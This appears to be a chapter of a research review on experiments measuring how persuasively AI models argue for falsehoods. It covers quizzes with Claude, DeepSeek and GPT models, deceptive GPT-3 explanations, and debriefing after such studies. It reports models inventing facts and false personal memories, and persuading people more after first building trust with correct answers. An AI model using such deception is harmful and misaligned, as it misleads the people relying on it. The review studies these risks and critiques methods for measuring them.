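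## Quiz experiments with correct and incorrect target answers

In a quiz experiment, researchers can have an AI argue for falsehoods that hardly matter to anyone. Participants choose between two answers to each question, and a persuader argues for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The researchers know which answers are right, so they can score every response and give participants a list of all the correct answers at the end.

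### Lower stakes and less realism

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran the main quiz experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. They told participants that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful". The warning makes the deception easier to defend, but it may put people on their guard, and a propagandist would not give one.

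The warning is also mild, because an unhelpful partner could just be ignorant, whereas this one had private instructions to argue for the wrong answer on about half the questions. Jones and colleagues gave a similar warning in their reasoning experiments. Participants whose adviser had argued for four wrong answers in a row recognized that it was often wrong, but thought honest error about as likely as an instruction to mislead them. Their consent form had said that the study required some deception and that a full debriefing would follow, so they had at least authorized the deception.

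Low stakes can also make people easier to persuade, because changing your mind about a trivia answer won't strain your friendships the way changing your mind about a vaccine or an election might. A quiz could therefore understate an AI's persuasive power because of the warning, or overstate it because the subject is trivial.

Participants can still miss out on a bonus because of the deception. Schoenegger and colleagues paid £10 bonuses to the most accurate quiz takers, but the number of deceptive arguments each person heard varied by chance, and at least one person heard only deceptive ones. A debriefing corrects the answers but doesn't give anyone a second chance at the bonus, so a board could reasonably ask researchers to base bonuses only on questions without deception.

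### An early test at Google DeepMind

*Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a technical report on one of Google's openly released models, describes a quiz test called Web of Lies. The report credits the method to Phuong and colleagues, who also ran the charity-donation experiment. Participants had short conversations with the model about simple factual questions, such as whether Italy or Mexico had tomatoes first. The model argued for the correct answer in half of the conversations and the incorrect answer in the other half. Participants gave their answer and their confidence in it before and after each conversation.

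The four models tested moved people toward the correct answer by 18% to 22% on average. When they argued for the incorrect answer, Gemini 1.0 Pro moved people 9% toward it, and the effects of the other three were too small to distinguish from zero. Human persuaders did about equally well in both directions, at 20% and 23%, although the margins of error were 13 and 14 points.

The symmetry assumption would have greatly exaggerated how well these models could mislead people. The test of truthful persuasion also did not identify the most deceptive model. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra scored 22% and 21% on it, but only Pro persuaded people of wrong answers. The averages don't show whether the weaker models argued badly for falsehoods or stopped arguing for them. Within a year, however, another company's model was better than people at persuading quiz takers of wrong answers.

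### Claude against paid human persuaders

In February 2025, Schoenegger and colleagues recruited 1,242 Americans and assigned them at random to be quiz takers or persuaders. One fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The most successful human persuaders earned £10 bonuses, because a comparison with people who had no reason to try would overstate how persuasive the AI was relative to humans.

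Each quiz had ten questions of three kinds. Some were true-or-false trivia. Others paired the right answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incan or the nonexistent "Shiamesh" civilization lacked a written language. The rest were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer.

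Claude's instructions described the quiz as a game in which the partner had agreed to be lied to. In one conversation, Claude told a participant that the *Beagle* had been Captain Cook's ship and that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour*. It claimed to remember this from a history of science class.

The researchers first measured the agreement rate, the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader had argued for. Claude's agreement rate was 88.6% when it argued for correct answers and 45.7% when it argued for incorrect ones. For human persuaders, the rates were 85.1% and 35.4%. Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders in both cases, by a wider margin when arguing for incorrect answers.

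Quiz takers agreed with Claude about 43 percentage points more often when it argued for the correct answer than when it argued for the incorrect one, but nearly all of that gap would exist without any persuasion. The agreement rate includes everyone who would have chosen the assigned answer anyway. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so a persuader who said nothing would have had an agreement rate of about 70% when assigned the correct answer and 30% when assigned the incorrect one.

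### Three ways to measure the change

Measuring the effect of the arguments requires comparing quiz takers who received them with those who worked alone. Average accuracy was 70.2% for people working alone, 82.4% when Claude argued for correct answers, and 55.1% when it argued for incorrect ones. Whether the two effects are equal in size depends on the scale used to measure them. The calculations below use group averages.

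Measured in percentage points, deceptive persuasion looks slightly stronger than truthful persuasion. Truthful persuasion raised quiz accuracy by 12.2 points, and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 15.1. This scale measures how many answers changed, which matters for estimating total harm.

Measured as a share of the answers it could change, truthful persuasion looks almost twice as strong as deceptive persuasion. Of 1,000 answers people give alone, about 298 would be wrong and 702 right. Truthful persuasion corrected a net 122 of the 298 wrong answers, or 41%, while deceptive persuasion made a net 151 of the 702 right answers wrong, or about 22%. This share roughly measures how likely a persuader is to change the mind of someone who starts on the other side.

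**Log-odds.** The odds of a correct answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Alone, they were 702 to 298, or 2.36. Truthful persuasion raised them to 4.68, which is about double, and deceptive persuasion lowered them to 1.23, which is about half. Taking the natural logarithm turns doubling and halving into equal steps in opposite directions:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of correct answers.

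In log-odds, the changes are +0.69 and −0.65, so the effects in the two directions look about equal in size. Statisticians often use log-odds for yes-or-no outcomes because moving from 90% to 95% is in one sense harder than moving from 50% to 55%. But doubling the odds is not necessarily psychologically equivalent to halving them.

The same data thus support all three possible conclusions. The difference between the two changes could also be due to chance, since it was only 2.9 points and the published spreads imply a margin of error of roughly 6 or 7 points.

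The solo group is also an imperfect baseline. People working alone could move on after 20 seconds, while people with a partner had to spend at least two minutes on each question. If the extra time alone would have raised accuracy by 2 points, the true effects would be +10.2 points for persuasion toward correct answers and −17.1 points for persuasion toward incorrect ones. The effect of incorrect persuasion would then be more clearly the larger of the two in percentage points.

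### How the choice of questions changes the result

Schoenegger and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 12 questions that more than 90% of solo quiz takers had answered correctly. With those questions removed, truthful persuasion had the larger effect even in percentage points, raising accuracy by 15.3 points while deceptive persuasion lowered it by 10.9.

If all the questions carried equal weight, these figures imply that truthful persuasion raised accuracy on the 12 easy questions by only about 1 point, since there was almost no room for improvement, while deceptive persuasion lowered it by about 30. Some of the largest drops in accuracy that Claude caused were apparently on facts that nearly everyone knew. A quiz made up of such questions would make deceptive persuasion look far more effective than truthful persuasion, and a very hard quiz could do the reverse.

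Nobody yet knew the outcomes of the forecast questions, so persuaders received only the recent trend. When told to be truthful, they argued that the trend would continue, which turned out to be right for 14 of the 18 forecasts. Participants could therefore agree with a "truthful" persuader and still be wrong, which is why their rate of agreement with Claude (88.6%) is higher than their accuracy (82.4%). On the remaining questions, from a baseline of roughly 80%, Claude raised accuracy by about 14 points when arguing for correct answers and lowered it by about 19 when arguing for incorrect ones. In log-odds, these changes are about +1.4 and −0.95, so truthful persuasion had the larger effect on that scale, whereas the two effects are nearly equal when the forecasts are included.

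### The follow-up with DeepSeek v3

The researchers then ran a second quiz with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasts with six questions about finance and twelve about conspiracies. The persuasion group had 374 participants, and a new solo group had 185.

These topics bring back some of the risks that a quiz is supposed to avoid. One false statement was that COVID vaccines affect fertility and that someone is covering this up. Another was that gold had outperformed the American stock market over a century, which could cost a believer money. Half of the conspiracy statements were true, such as the claim that tobacco companies had hidden evidence about smoking. A deceptive persuader therefore had to promote conspiracy theories on some questions and deny real conspiracies on others. The combined result doesn't measure how well DeepSeek can persuade people of a conspiracy theory.

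DeepSeek raised accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6% when it argued for correct answers and lowered it to 57.8% when it argued for incorrect ones, a gain of 8.3 points and a loss of 17.5. On the trivia and invented-answer questions that both quizzes included, it was about as persuasive as the earlier human persuaders when truthful. It was more persuasive than they were when deceptive, with an agreement rate of 34.7% compared with their 28.2%. Schoenegger and colleagues note that high baseline accuracy may explain part of this pattern.

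Researchers can test the three scales by using each one to predict the effect of deceptive persuasion from the effect of truthful persuasion. For each persuader, the table shows the accuracy that would result if deception had an effect equal and opposite to that of truthful persuasion.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after truthful persuasion | Measured accuracy after deception | Predicted: points | Predicted: share of room | Predicted: log-odds |
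|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 58.0% | 41.5% | 54.2% |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 62.4% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 67.0% | 50.0% | 64.6% |

Percentage points and log-odds both work well for Claude and the human persuaders. For DeepSeek, percentage points underestimate the damage by 9 points and log-odds by 7. Share of room overestimates the damage for all three, by 8 to 14 points. A researcher who validated the log-odds method on Claude and then used it to test DeepSeek would have been falsely reassured. Researchers also need to choose the scale in advance, because results can often look symmetric on at least one scale.

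### Questions that start near even odds

Schoenegger and colleagues recommend that future studies use questions with a baseline accuracy closer to 50%, so that accuracy has equal room to rise or fall. The reasoning questions that Jones and colleagues used come close, with people answering 47% of them correctly in a preliminary test.

The adviser always disagreed with the participant on the last of the five questions, so every success there meant that the participant had changed their answer. In the first experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 succeeded 76% of the time when arguing for the truth and 82% when arguing for a falsehood, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment also found no advantage to arguing for the truth on the last question.

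In both experiments, the last question was one the participant had felt unsure about, with confidence averaging little more than 20%. The fourth experiment used a newer model, GPT-5, and questions on which people's confidence averaged 90%. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time when arguing for the truth and 63% when arguing for falsehoods, a difference just short of statistical significance. The gap was much larger for human persuaders, who succeeded 65% of the time with the truth and 33% with falsehoods. The researchers had dropped six questions on which models often conceded, which probably made defending falsehoods easier.

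Researchers therefore can't tell from a 50% baseline alone whether persuasion is symmetric. A group can score 50% because everyone is guessing, or because half are confidently right and half are confidently wrong. Both groups have the same log-odds, and their accuracy can rise or fall equally far, but correct answers may have an advantage only in the confident group. To predict deceptive persuasion, researchers need to know how sure people are as well as how often they are right.

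### Learning to distrust a deceptive persuader

In the Claude quiz, deception became less effective as the quiz went on. Claude's agreement rate on deceptive questions fell by about 1.6 points per question, or 14 points between the first question and the tenth, but did not clearly decline on truthful questions. DeepSeek showed the same pattern, falling 1.3 points per deceptive question, while human persuaders remained equally effective throughout. The average effect of a deceptive AI therefore depends partly on how long the quiz is.

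Participants didn't see the correct answers until the end, so they had to notice the deception themselves. After participants stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it, their overall agreement with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. Catching Claude in a lie may have caused this distrust, but prior knowledge could also explain it, because knowledgeable people would both catch more lies and agree less often. However, knowledgeable people should also have agreed less with human persuaders who lied, and the researchers found no such drop.

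Another possible cause is that participants grew tired of the AI's style. Another AI reviewed the chats and judged that both models repeated their rhetorical habits more than people did. But boredom alone doesn't explain why deceptive arguments lost so much more of their persuasiveness than truthful ones.

Jones and colleagues tested distrust directly by controlling the adviser's record. In their third experiment, an AI adviser gave either four right answers or four wrong ones, then tried to talk the participant out of the correct answer they felt surest about. Half of the participants learned the right answer after every question. Among those in this half who talked with the AI, the adviser with a perfect record succeeded 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong succeeded 21% of the time. Among those who weren't told the answers, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that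 could easily be due to chance. Participants who faced the always-wrong adviser without corrections had been about 95% sure of the correct answer it argued against.

This seems to conflict with the gradual loss of trust in the Claude quiz, but a similar decline may have been too small to detect here. At 1.6 points per question, trust would fall only about 6 points over four questions, while the margin of error was about 20 points with 97 people in the comparison without answers. Quiz takers in the Claude experiment also knew more of the answers, so they had more opportunities to catch the AI in a lie.

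Correcting each falsehood immediately is the safest way to run a quiz, but it teaches participants to distrust the persuader, which reduces the effect researchers are trying to measure. An ethics board that requires immediate corrections should expect the study to underestimate the effect of deceptive persuasion outside the laboratory, where a chatbot's false claim may go uncorrected for years.

Mixing correct and incorrect answers also affects the estimate of how persuasive an AI is. In the fourth experiment, where participants learned each answer, GPT-5 succeeded on the last question 90% of the time after four right answers, but only 55% of the time after two right and two wrong. A quiz in which the same AI lies about half the time may therefore understate both how persuasive an honest adviser could become and the danger of an AI that builds trust with correct answers before lying. In the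 first experiment, GPT-4.5 gave 24 participants four correct answers in a row, then argued for a wrong one and persuaded 23 of them.

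## Experiments with deceptive AI explanations

The quiz persuaders talked with each participant for minutes, but AI systems often give people only a verdict and a sentence or two of reasons. A deceptive explanation is an AI-written reason for an incorrect verdict on whether a statement is true. For the false statement that the black box in a plane is black, Danry and colleagues used one claiming that the paint is "commonly known as matte black". The preprint's illustration reverses the labels, but the full list of materials correctly labels this explanation as deceptive.

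Comparing the matte-black explanation with a bare wrong label, "This is TRUE", shows what the reason adds. The explanation is deceptive because the researchers asked for a reason to believe something they knew was false. A chatbot could also produce the same sentence by honest mistake, so the results are relevant to AI errors as well as to propaganda.

An explanation can't adapt to each person's doubts the way a persuasive dialogue can, so researchers can read every false claim before any participant does. An ethics board may prefer explanations for this reason.

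### How the researchers made the explanations

The peer-reviewed *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports only on news headlines, while the 2024 preprint also covers trivia. The preprint gives the total number of participants as both 1,192 and 1,199, but the tables in both versions list 589 Americans who rated headlines and 610 who rated trivia.

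Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI verdict and could revise their answer. Participants were randomly assigned to see the verdict alone or with an explanation. All of them received both honest and deceptive feedback.

The researchers generated the explanations by giving GPT-3 12 sample explanations based on articles by PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, and having it complete the sentences "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because". For each of 40 headlines, GPT-3 wrote five honest and five deceptive explanations. The researchers ranked these by how closely they matched the headline's meaning and how little they repeated words. They kept the highest-ranked ones, checked their facts and logic, and discarded those that did not fit the intended verdict. They then removed others at random to get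 similar numbers of logical and illogical explanations. This left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

Because the researchers selected explanations in this way, their result probably overstates the effect of the first explanation GPT-3 would have written. It may still be realistic for a planned propaganda campaign, since a propagandist would also throw away weak drafts. The result is not an upper limit, because the ranking did not measure persuasiveness and the researchers deliberately kept some illogical explanations. One of them supports the claim that former vice president Dick Cheney was hanged at Guantánamo Bay by citing a photo of a man "in his underwear" who is also "wearing an orange shirt and black pants".

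The checking also missed errors in the honest explanations. One explanation correctly denies that the radius is a leg bone but says the bone in the lower leg is the femur, which is the thigh bone.

The headlines were riskier than the trivia because one false headline claimed that vaccinated people could harm others by shedding spike proteins.

### What an explanation adds to a label

The table gives the average ratings of headlines after feedback, calculated from the coefficients in the 2025 version.

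| Headline and feedback | After a correct verdict | After a wrong verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, label only | 1.68 | 2.39 | +0.71 |
| False headline, label and explanation | 1.61 | 2.64 | +1.03 |
| True headline, label only | 3.62 | 2.61 | −1.01 |
| True headline, label and explanation | 3.77 | 2.36 | −1.41 |

Without explanations, wrong labels made false headlines 0.71 points more believable than correct labels did, and adding explanations widened this difference by 0.32 points. For true headlines, the difference between wrong and correct labels was 1.01 points, and explanations widened it by 0.40.

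The text of both versions gives larger figures for true headlines, according to which wrong labels lowered belief by 1.72 points and explanations by another 0.72. These figures are interaction terms, which measure how the effect on true headlines differs from the effect on false ones. Adding them to the effects on false headlines gives the effects on true headlines, which are 0.71 − 1.72 = −1.01 for labels and 0.32 − 0.72 = −0.40 for explanations.

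Some of the widening comes from honest explanations, which made correct labels slightly more convincing. Compared with a wrong label alone, a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.25 points and lowered belief in true ones by 0.25. Compared with a correct label alone, an honest explanation moved belief in the right direction by only 0.07 and 0.15 points. A researcher who tested only honest explanations might therefore have underestimated the effect of deceptive ones.

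However, honest explanations also had less room to change ratings. After a correct label, the average rating of a false headline was 1.68, only 0.68 above the bottom of the scale. The honest explanation covered about 10% of that distance, and the deceptive explanation covered about 10% of the much longer distance to the top. For true headlines, the shares were 11% for honest explanations and 16% for deceptive ones. As in the quizzes, a test of honest persuasion predicts the effect of deception reasonably well on one scale (here, the share of the available distance) and badly on another (here, rating points).

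Wrong labels alone had larger effects on trivia than on headlines, raising belief in false statements by 1.19 points and lowering belief in true ones by 1.38. Adding explanations had no significant further effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people are less invested in trivia and may not need a reason to accept a label. Participants also said they knew less about the false trivia than about the false headlines. Researchers who tested only trivia would have missed the effect of explanations on beliefs about the news.

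### Whether deception persuades more than honesty

Danry and colleagues also claim that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. They compared the average size of the change in participants' ratings, ignoring its direction. On false headlines, ratings changed by 0.68 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.39 after an honest one. On true headlines, the figures were 0.94 and 0.54. The researchers had preregistered the experiment but not this comparison. Their own summary, MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), repeats the claim, but the project page also lists a manuscript by the same team whose more cautious title calls deceptive systems "just as convincing" as honest ones.

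The difference could arise even if readers found both kinds of explanation equally convincing, because an honest verdict often matches what readers already think, which leaves less room for their beliefs to change.

The published averages can be used to estimate how much this matters. False headlines had an average rating of 1.61 after honest explanations, a change of 0.39, so the starting average was at most 2.00. After deceptive explanations, the average was 2.64, a change of 0.68, so the starting average was at least 1.96. If participants started at the same level in both cases, that level was very close to 2. The same reasoning gives a starting average of about 3.25 for true headlines. It also implies that nearly all the changes were toward the AI's verdict, since substantial movement the other way would make these estimates inconsistent.

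| Headline and explanation | AI's verdict | Average change | Largest possible change | Share of possible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, honest | False | 0.39 | 1.00 | 39% |
| False headline, deceptive | True | 0.68 | 3.00 | 23% |
| True headline, honest | True | 0.54 | 1.75 | 31% |
| True headline, deceptive | False | 0.94 | 2.25 | 42% |

Measured this way, deceptive explanations were less persuasive than honest ones for false headlines and more persuasive for true headlines. In both cases, the explanation that called the headline false was more persuasive. People may find it easier to doubt a headline than to accept it, whether or not it is true. That would fit the conspiracy experiments, in which debunking produced more large changes of mind than bunking. The researchers did not test this idea, and it depends on the choice of scale, but it explains the pattern at least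 as well as a general advantage for deception.

Another way to handle unequal starting points is to count only people who initially disagreed with the AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often such people switched to the AI's suggestion. Among participants with experience of AI who read text explanations, 51.1% switched when the AI was right and they were wrong, compared with 36.9% when the AI was wrong and they were right. This suggests that AI is more persuasive when it is right, though people who start with the right answer may also have better reasons for keeping it.

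### Logic, knowledge and reflection as protection

An explanation is logically valid if, were it true, the verdict would have to be correct. The matte-black explanation is valid, because a box with matte black paint would be black. GPT-3 supported a headline about President Biden begging Donald Trump for nuclear codes by saying that Trump's campaign had accused Biden of hiding from his record. This explanation is invalid, because the accusation, even if the campaign made it, has nothing to do with nuclear codes.

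Danry and colleagues found that the effect of deception on belief in false headlines was 0.35 points smaller when the explanation was invalid. The preprint describes this as an increase in belief, but the coefficient is negative, and the 2025 version corrects the wording. It also says that invalid explanations for false headlines did not affect people, but the coefficients imply that a wrong verdict still raised belief by 0.57 points with an invalid explanation, compared with 0.92 with a valid one.

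Even the smaller claim rests on only the 11 false headlines in the preprint's list, four with valid deceptive explanations and seven with invalid ones. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so comparing valid with invalid explanations also meant comparing different headlines. The headline about Cheney's hanging had an invalid explanation, while one about Elon Musk offering to buy Facebook had a valid one. Readers may have resisted the Cheney headline mainly because it was less plausible. It would be better to write valid and invalid explanations for the same headline and choose between them at random.

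For true headlines, the researchers found no significant effect of validity. The coefficient they cite tests whether the effect of validity differed between true and false headlines, and that difference was also not significant. The data therefore don't show that logic protects people in one case but not the other.

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab suggest that teaching people logic could help them resist deception. This might help against careless explanations, but it would not help against the logically valid one that relies on the false claim that flight recorders are matte black. To reject that explanation, a reader has to know or find out what color flight recorders are.

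People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline tended to believe false headlines less when they received other kinds of feedback, but this tendency nearly disappeared when they read deceptive explanations. Danry and colleagues report that these people were more susceptible to deceptive explanations of false headlines, with a coefficient of 0.18, which is again a difference between conditions. Adding the relevant coefficients shows that, among participants who read deceptive explanations, belief in false headlines was about 0.05 points lower for each standard deviation of claimed knowledge. People who claimed more knowledge therefore do not seem to have been more gullible than others who read the same explanations.

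The direction of causation is also uncertain. Participants rated their own knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a detailed false explanation may have made some of them feel better informed. A short factual test before the experiment would measure what they already knew.

Cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an intuitive answer before accepting it, was not significantly related to how much deceptive feedback on headlines influenced people. The researchers measured it with only three questions, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. Wrong labels influenced people more if they trusted the AI, but adding explanations did not significantly strengthen that relation.

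### Misleading explanations from newer systems

GPT-3 was several generations old when the results appeared at a conference in 2025. Newer models can write more coherent reasons, which could make deception more effective, but people have also become more familiar with AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants with prior AI experience switched to incorrect suggestions 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for those without. Participants with experience may differ in other ways too, so the difference doesn't prove that using AI teaches people to spot its errors.

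In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested explanations from modern language models on more than 200 people. They kept the AI's wrong answer fixed and varied the explanation's reasoning, evidence, tone and presentation. Participants reported nearly the same trust in these explanations as in explanations of correct answers. Misleading explanations worked best when they resembled expert communication, with a neutral tone and authoritative evidence such as citations or statistics. People were more vulnerable on hard tasks. They were also more vulnerable in factual fields such as medicine than in mathematics or law, where they may be able to check more of the reasoning themselves.

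People can trust two advisers equally and still be persuaded more by one of them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked participants for a more direct judgment, which was whether to accept an AI's answer. High school graduates saw difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for judging them correctly.

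The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation arguing for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The acceptance rates below for wrong answers were calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
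|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. But in their data, an argument for the answer raised acceptance by about 14 percentage points when the answer was correct and only 5 points when it was wrong. They also say that such explanations increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Yet that share was highest in the group that saw only answers, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% in the group that read one-sided arguments.

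Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of 5 points could easily be due to chance. Showing both sides appeared to lower acceptance of wrong answers by about 6 points, but even that result needs a larger test. If the effect is real, showing both sides could protect people who cannot check an answer themselves, because they can still compare two arguments.

This design also doesn't require an AI to deceive anyone, since the wrong answers were the model's own mistakes. That makes it easier for an ethics board to approve, and it measures a problem that users already face. But a deliberate deceiver can choose which falsehood to defend and discard unconvincing explanations, so an experiment with accidental errors may underestimate how persuasive deliberate deception could be.

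## Debriefing and the measurement of lasting false beliefs

After a deceptive experiment, researchers must tell participants that they were misled, correct each false claim they heard, and provide evidence that their beliefs have returned to what they were before the experiment. Few published studies document all of this. *Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research* (Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 346 papers in which researchers had exposed people to misinformation that could affect their real beliefs. Only 27% reported any debriefing, 23% reported one that addressed the specific falsehoods, and one paper reported measuring whether the debriefing had worked.

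Debriefing practice is somewhat better than the papers suggest. The reviewers surveyed the researchers and received replies covering 97 of the papers. The researchers said they had debriefed participants in 73% of these, but had measured the effect of the debriefing in only 4%.

Correcting specific claims matters because a general notice can leave false beliefs in place and weaken true ones. *Debriefings in Misinformation Research Should Include Fact-Checks to Reduce False Beliefs* describes an experiment with 896 Americans who received no debriefing, a standard one, or one with fact-checks and links to sources. Only the debriefing with fact-checks significantly reduced belief in the false news. The standard debriefing slightly reduced belief in the true news instead.

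### A closing notice and a corrective conversation

Danry and colleagues' study of deceptive explanations ended with only a general notice, although a typical participant had seen around ten wrong verdicts. Participants received no item-by-item correction and did not rate their beliefs after the notice, so nobody knows how many of the false beliefs remained.

The researchers had checked GPT-3's explanations in advance, so with little extra work they could have improved the debriefing by showing each participant the 20 statements again with the right answers. They would have needed to recheck those answers first, since some of their "honest" explanations contained errors.

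The conspiracy experiments needed a different method because nobody knew beforehand what the chatbot would claim. After a bunking conversation, Costello and colleagues told participants in writing that some of the AI's evidence could be untrue or invented, and had them confirm that they had probably heard false claims. Participants then talked with a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and the first chatbot's secret instructions, and whose task was to identify and rebut each false claim. Afterward, they rated the theory a third time.

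The affirmation doesn't show that participants understood the text above it, because they can click a button without understanding. Greene and colleagues recommend testing comprehension, for example with a multiple-choice question. *Labeling AI-generated media online*, a study of AI-generated images, had respondents declare in writing that they knew the content was fake, which takes slightly more effort than clicking a button.

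The table shows how belief changed in the first two conspiracy experiments, in points on the 0–100 scale, as Costello and colleagues reported in the January version of their paper. The columns don't add up exactly, probably because the researchers estimated them with different statistical methods.

| Experiment | After bunking | Change during correction | Final rating compared with start | Debunking group compared with start |
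|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | +13.7 | −17.7 | −5.8 | −12.1 |
| Study 2 | +11.9 | −14.6 | −3.2 | −12.9 |

On average, the correction more than reversed the effect of bunking. It also reversed the effect in Study 4, where there was often more to correct. Of the claims Gemini 3 Pro made in support of a theory, 88.6% were false, compared with 82.1% for Grok 4 and 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o, an older model, handled all the corrections. However, the third rating measured belief in the theory as a whole, so someone could stop believing in chemtrails and still believe in a laboratory report that the first chatbot had invented.

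The ratings also can't show which part of the debriefing worked, since the disclosure, the affirmation and the conversation all came before the third rating. Clayton and colleagues' improved debriefing, which combined similar elements, made beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect. Moving a debriefing earlier without the other changes helped only Democrats. The fact-check and the required affirmation therefore seem to matter more than speed, but nobody has separated their effects.

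An affirmation could also make a debriefing look more effective than it is. People who have just confirmed that something was false may rate it as false to be consistent, or to avoid looking foolish. Clayton and colleagues leave open whether their participants' change of belief was sincere or lasting.

### Whether ending below the starting point is a success

If a debriefing is meant to return people to their original level of belief, leaving them 5.8 points below it is an overshoot. The participants had agreed to discuss a theory they felt unsure about, but had not asked anyone to make them doubt it.

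This complaint is weak for most of them, because the automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so lower belief usually meant more accurate belief. A correction designed to return participants exactly to their starting level of belief would have to withhold accurate information once they reached that level, which would be hard to justify on ethical grounds.

The complaint is much stronger for the 2% of theories that the fact-check rated true. Study 1 had about 546 people in the bunking group, so roughly 11 may have named a true theory. If the correction left them doubting it, the debriefing caused a new harm. Another 7% of theories, which would correspond to about 38 people in Study 1, were neither clearly true nor clearly false. For these participants, the correcting AI could rebut the invented evidence without giving a verdict on the theory, and researchers could report this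 group's final ratings separately.

The average rating can also fall even when the correction fails for some participants. Suppose 90% of participants end 8 points below their starting rating and 10% end 14 points above it. The average change is −5.8 points, the same as in Study 1, but about 55 of the 546 people leave more convinced of the theory than when they arrived. An ethics board should therefore ask what share of participants ended well above their first rating.

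A final rating below the starting one does not prove that bunking had no lasting effect. People in Study 1 who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting rating, while those who heard the case for it and then the correction ended only 5.8 points below. In Study 2, the gap between the two groups was nearly 10 points. The false arguments may still have been raising belief after the correction. Or the corrective conversation may have lowered belief less because it was narrower, since its task was to rebut particular claims, whereas the debunking chatbot attacked the whole theory. A group that had an unrelated chat first and then talked with a debunking GPT-4o would help separate these explanations.

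### How corrected falsehoods keep their influence

Psychologists call this possible residue the continued influence effect. In the standard test, which *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* describes, one group reads material containing a falsehood and later a correction, while a control group reads the same material without the falsehood. The corrected group typically still reasons or feels differently from the control group. Because the test compares the corrected group with unexposed people rather than with its own earlier ratings, it can show continued influence even when belief in the falsehood has fallen below its starting point.

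*Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* reviews explanations for the effect. People build a causal account of events, and if a correction removes one part without replacing it, they may fill the gap with the falsehood again. They may also remember the claim but forget the correction. For chemtrails, this suggests that the second chatbot should explain why aircraft leave white trails as well as say that the leaked memo was fabricated. The effect is not universal, though. *Did he or didn't he?* reports mixed evidence on whether retracted allegations continue to affect what people think of a person.

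Ordinary debriefings often leave some influence behind. In the vaccine experiment by Clayton and colleagues, hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points above the control group's level without a debriefing and 8.4 points above it after a standard one. The difference of 5.9 points has a margin of error of about 7, so the debriefing may have removed most of the effect or none of it. The remaining 8.4 points are harder to attribute to chance.

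Greenspan and Loftus tested debriefing over a longer period in *What happens after debriefing?* (2021). In the first experiment, 373 students watched a 45-second video of a theft and then answered questions, some of which contained false details, such as a red jacket that was actually gray. Only some students were debriefed, but all took another test about a week later. Some of the debriefed students still gave the false answers. A second experiment, with 439 people, compared a typical debriefing with an enhanced one that named and described the false details. The enhanced debriefing eliminated the effect of those details.

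Most people also seem to accept corrections about their own lives. *Unringing the bell* followed 123 people after researchers tried to convince them they had once been lost in a shopping mall as children. Before the debriefing, 52% believed it, compared with 6.8% afterward and 8% three days later.

Greene and Murphy's study is closer to the conspiracy experiments because it used invented news about COVID-19. Its debriefing showed participants each fake story again and explained that the researchers had made it up. A week later, here too, participants believed these stories slightly less than fake stories they were seeing for the first time, rating their truthfulness at 18.9 out of 100 compared with 22.1. But they were more likely to say they remembered the events described. For a story about a dangerous vaccine, 7.1% of those who had seen it before said so, compared with 2.1% of those who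 had not.

Some falsehoods were much harder to correct than others. One story linked the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy known for misusing Facebook data. Even after a second debriefing at the end of the follow-up, about 22% of participants said they believed it. The true figure could be higher, because the final analysis included only 1,547 of the original 4,228 participants, and people who resented the deception may have been less willing to return.

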